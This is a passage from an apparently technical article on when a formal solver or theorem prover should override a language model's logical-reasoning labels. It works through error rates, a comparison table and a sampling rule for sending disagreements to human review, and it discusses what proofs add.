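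In a separate test on five hard benchmarks, a small model trained on the full attempts scored 58.5%, while one trained only on their final answers scored 40.7%. Seeing correct answers therefore doesn't account for the improvement.

### When the checker should override the model

Let m be the model's error rate, t the checker's error rate on problems that it decides, and s the share of problems that it decides. If the checker always overrides the model on those problems, and the model is equally accurate on the rest, the new error rate is

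(1 − s) × m + s × t.

The change is s × (t − m), so overriding helps exactly when t is below m. The share s affects only the size of the change.

Suppose that the checker decides every problem and that 5% of its translations are wrong, each producing a wrong label. This is close to the error rate of ARc's approvals. Suppose also that the model and the translation err independently, and that they give the same wrong label when both fail. For 1,000 statements, the results are:

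| | Model errs 20% of the time | Model errs 2% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels without the checker | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong labels that the checker corrects | 190 | 19 |
| Correct labels that it spoils | 40 | 49 |
| Wrong labels if it always overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Disagreements between model and checker | 230 | 68 |
| Disagreements in which the checker is right | 83% | 28% |

The same checker removes three quarters of the weaker model's errors but more than doubles the number of errors from the stronger model. If it could decide only 60% of the problems, the error rates would be 11% for the weaker model and 3.8% for the stronger one.

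The checker is still useful for the stronger model if a person reviews the disagreements. Reviewing those 68 labels would uncover 19 of the 20 errors, which is justified if avoiding a wrong label is worth more than about four reviews. For the weaker model, overriding its label whenever the checker disagrees requires no reviews and leaves 50 errors. Reviewing all 230 disagreements instead would leave 10 but require about six reviews for each additional error avoided.

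The most doubtful assumption is that labeling errors and translation errors are independent. If the same model does both tasks, it may misread "unless" the same way twice, and the check will then confirm the wrong label.

In practice, a team can count corrections and spoiled labels on a sample without estimating m and t. In the experiments above, the counts were 326 to 19 when the prover revised "unknown", 19 to 11 when Z3 broke ties, and 3 to 7 when the prover could overturn definite labels. This leads to a rule for use:

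1. Label a sample of typical problems by hand, and run the model and the checker on it.
2. Sort the disagreements by the two labels involved, because a proof that replaces "unknown" may be far more reliable than an "unknown" that replaces "entailed".
3. Let the checker override in the groups where corrections clearly outnumber spoiled labels. If one kind of error does five times as much harm as another, count it five times.
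4. Send the other disagreements to a person if a wrong label costs more than the reviews needed to find it. Otherwise, keep the model's label and mark it "not verified".

If most problems rely on unstated knowledge or fall outside what the solver can decide, s is small and the check may not be worth setting up. Stricter filtering of translations, as in FOL-Proof by Clark and Katz, lowers t but also lowers s. Computing time is seldom an obstacle, since the simple joint check of Salla and colleagues took only 1.3 times as long as a direct answer. Reviewing a policy's formulas by hand can take hours, but it is worthwhile when there are many questions about the same policy.

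Premises that are already formal, like the Prolog programs described earlier, are the easiest case, because there is little to mistranslate.

### The separate value of a proof

A solver check can be useful even when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it can give users a proof to inspect. When Canoğlu and Qara ran the prover on definite verdicts, it made four more correct labels wrong than wrong labels correct, but it also found proofs for 96% of those verdicts. Even when a model is right 99% of the time, its users don't know which 1% is wrong, and a proof lets them examine the grounds for a particular label.

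A solver's proof covers only the formulas, and it may be vacuous if they contradict each other. Ganguly and colleagues point out that no automatic check can certify that a translation preserves a text's meaning. But a reader can use a proof or an unsat core to find which sentences to compare with their formulas.

A proof also shows which labels still hold when a premise changes. Suppose the first meeting may now start at 8 instead of 9, which changes only P1. The old schedule a = 9, b = 11 still satisfies the premises, so they remain consistent. The proof that the projector works does not use P1, so that label still holds. The proof that the second meeting starts at 11 or later uses P1, so that label needs rechecking. It changes from entailed to unknown, because the meetings could now start at 8 and 10. Without the proofs, the organizer would have to ask both questions again.
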